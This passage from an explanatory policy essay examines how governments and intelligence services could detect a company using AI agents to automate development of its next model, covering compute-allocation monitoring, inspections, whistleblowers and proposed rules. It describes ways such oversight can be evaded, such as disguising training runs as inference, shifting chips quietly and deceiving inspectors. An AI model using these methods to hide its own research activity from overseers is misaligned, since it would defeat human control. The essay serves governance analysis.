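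If a Chinese spy had obtained the chart without the explanation, officials in Beijing might have concluded that OpenAI was only pretending to pause while it pushed ahead with its strongest model. According to OpenAI, most of the computing power in those experiments went to runs meant to test new safety and security measures.

A foreign intelligence service could easily make the same mistake about a recursion. A company might set ten thousand agents to attack its own systems and fix the weaknesses they found. The service might detect the agents, the secrecy and the sudden demand for computing power, which are the same signs it would expect from a company building its next model. If it responded with a cyberattack, it would sabotage the safety work.

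### A missed recursion

A company could also begin a recursion without changing much that outsiders can see. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 for training and experiments, 60,000 to serve customers and 10,000 to run research agents. Over three months it raises its prices, loses half its customer traffic and gives the 30,000 spare chips to research agents. It now has four times as many agents, which design the next model while employees approve their plans in batches.

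The company still has 100,000 chips, and 70,000 of them still run finished models. Its power use has barely changed and nobody has lost their job. The most visible change is the price rise, which looks like an attempt to make more money.

OpenAI's figures show that a large shift in computing power between models can barely change the total. After the company restricted work with Astra on August 7, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell 59.2 percent in a week. The allocation to other models rose 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Someone monitoring only the total would have missed the restriction, and could as easily miss a shift towards a dangerous model.

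### Inspections and informants

Inspectors could look inside the datacentre, but the tools they would need are still in early development. IFP reports that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical methods for verifying how others use AI chips. It thinks it may be trivial to tell training from inference by power and temperature readings when nobody is trying to hide anything. But a developer could disguise a training run by making its power use resemble inference, at some cost.

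Another method is to rerun a small sample of a datacentre's work and check that it matches what the operator declared. This could expose a false record of a computation, but it might not show what the computation was for. IFP gives the extreme example of a rule that would let developers use reinforcement learning only to make models better aligned with human intentions, and suspects that compliance might be impossible to verify even in principle. A ban on automated research would raise a similar difficulty, because the same agent can fix a bug in a customer's program or in the code that trains its successor.

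The search therefore has to extend beyond chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for finding covert projects, monitoring declared high-risk organisations, checking declared chips and preventing dangerous technology from spreading. A state hiding a project could put great effort into defeating them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on the project and potentially billions more on deceiving inspectors.

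Researchers who objected to a secret project might be the best source, because they would know whether anyone still reviewed the agents' work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes options for protecting whistleblowers from suppression by their own state. But a government can't control when a whistleblower comes forward, and it would have to decide whether to believe them while the research continued.

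Scher and colleagues suggest that banned research might leave a physical trace. Under their draft treaty, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research. This check might catch a recursion after it had produced something useful, but not at its start.

A foreign intelligence service would probably find a model's capability easier to check than the research process. It needs to steal a model only once to test it, but it would need a continuing source inside the company to follow the research, because last month's records might not show what the AI agents are doing this month.

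### Rules that look at the process

Some rules and proposals already cover more than the finished model. For example, Anthropic requires its risk reports to cover internal models used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A Chinese official who read the public version would learn whether Anthropic acknowledged such use. But months pass between reports, so a short recursion could be over before the next one. The word "fully" also brings back the approval problem. If Claude led every project and a person approved each result, Anthropic could argue that the research was not yet fully autonomous.

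IFP would have the government specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to commercial uses of AI. IFP doesn't recommend particular thresholds, but it gives examples such as a rapid rise in models' reasoning scores or an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. These examples concern what models can do or how fast they improve, so a rule about activities might end up relying on capability tests.

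If the government published these thresholds, a rival would learn where the United States had set them. The rival might also notice a company shifting chips to commercial work, because customers would get more or cheaper service. It probably wouldn't learn which threshold the company had crossed unless someone disclosed it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that IFP describes, similarly mixes the two approaches. It would require reports on an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. The rule applies inside the company, but the model's ability triggers the report. The reports would go to the American government, so they would not warn Beijing directly.

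Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a simpler rule of waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The model would not be allowed to help with that work at all during the wait, so nobody would have to decide how much human involvement was enough. An inspector could look for violations in the records of who had used the model and for what. Deciding whether a model was "much stronger" would still require a capability test.

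The wait could also let rivals learn of a model before its developer uses it to build a successor. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview from February 24, when staff received it, Anthropic could not have started using it to build its successor until sometime between April 25 and May 25. The announcement on April 7 would have come 18 to 48 days before that work could begin. Rivals would lose this warning if the company responded to the rule by announcing its models later.

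The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators with enough access could see how a company divided its computing power and ask researchers whether they understood the agents' work. They might still need time to reach a judgment, as METR's staff did during their eleven weeks at Anthropic. Washington would probably know much sooner than it does now if an American company began a recursion. Beijing would learn only what Washington chose to share, and would have little reason to accept a reassurance it couldn't check. To judge a Chinese project, Washington would still need spies or an agreement that let inspectors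 in.
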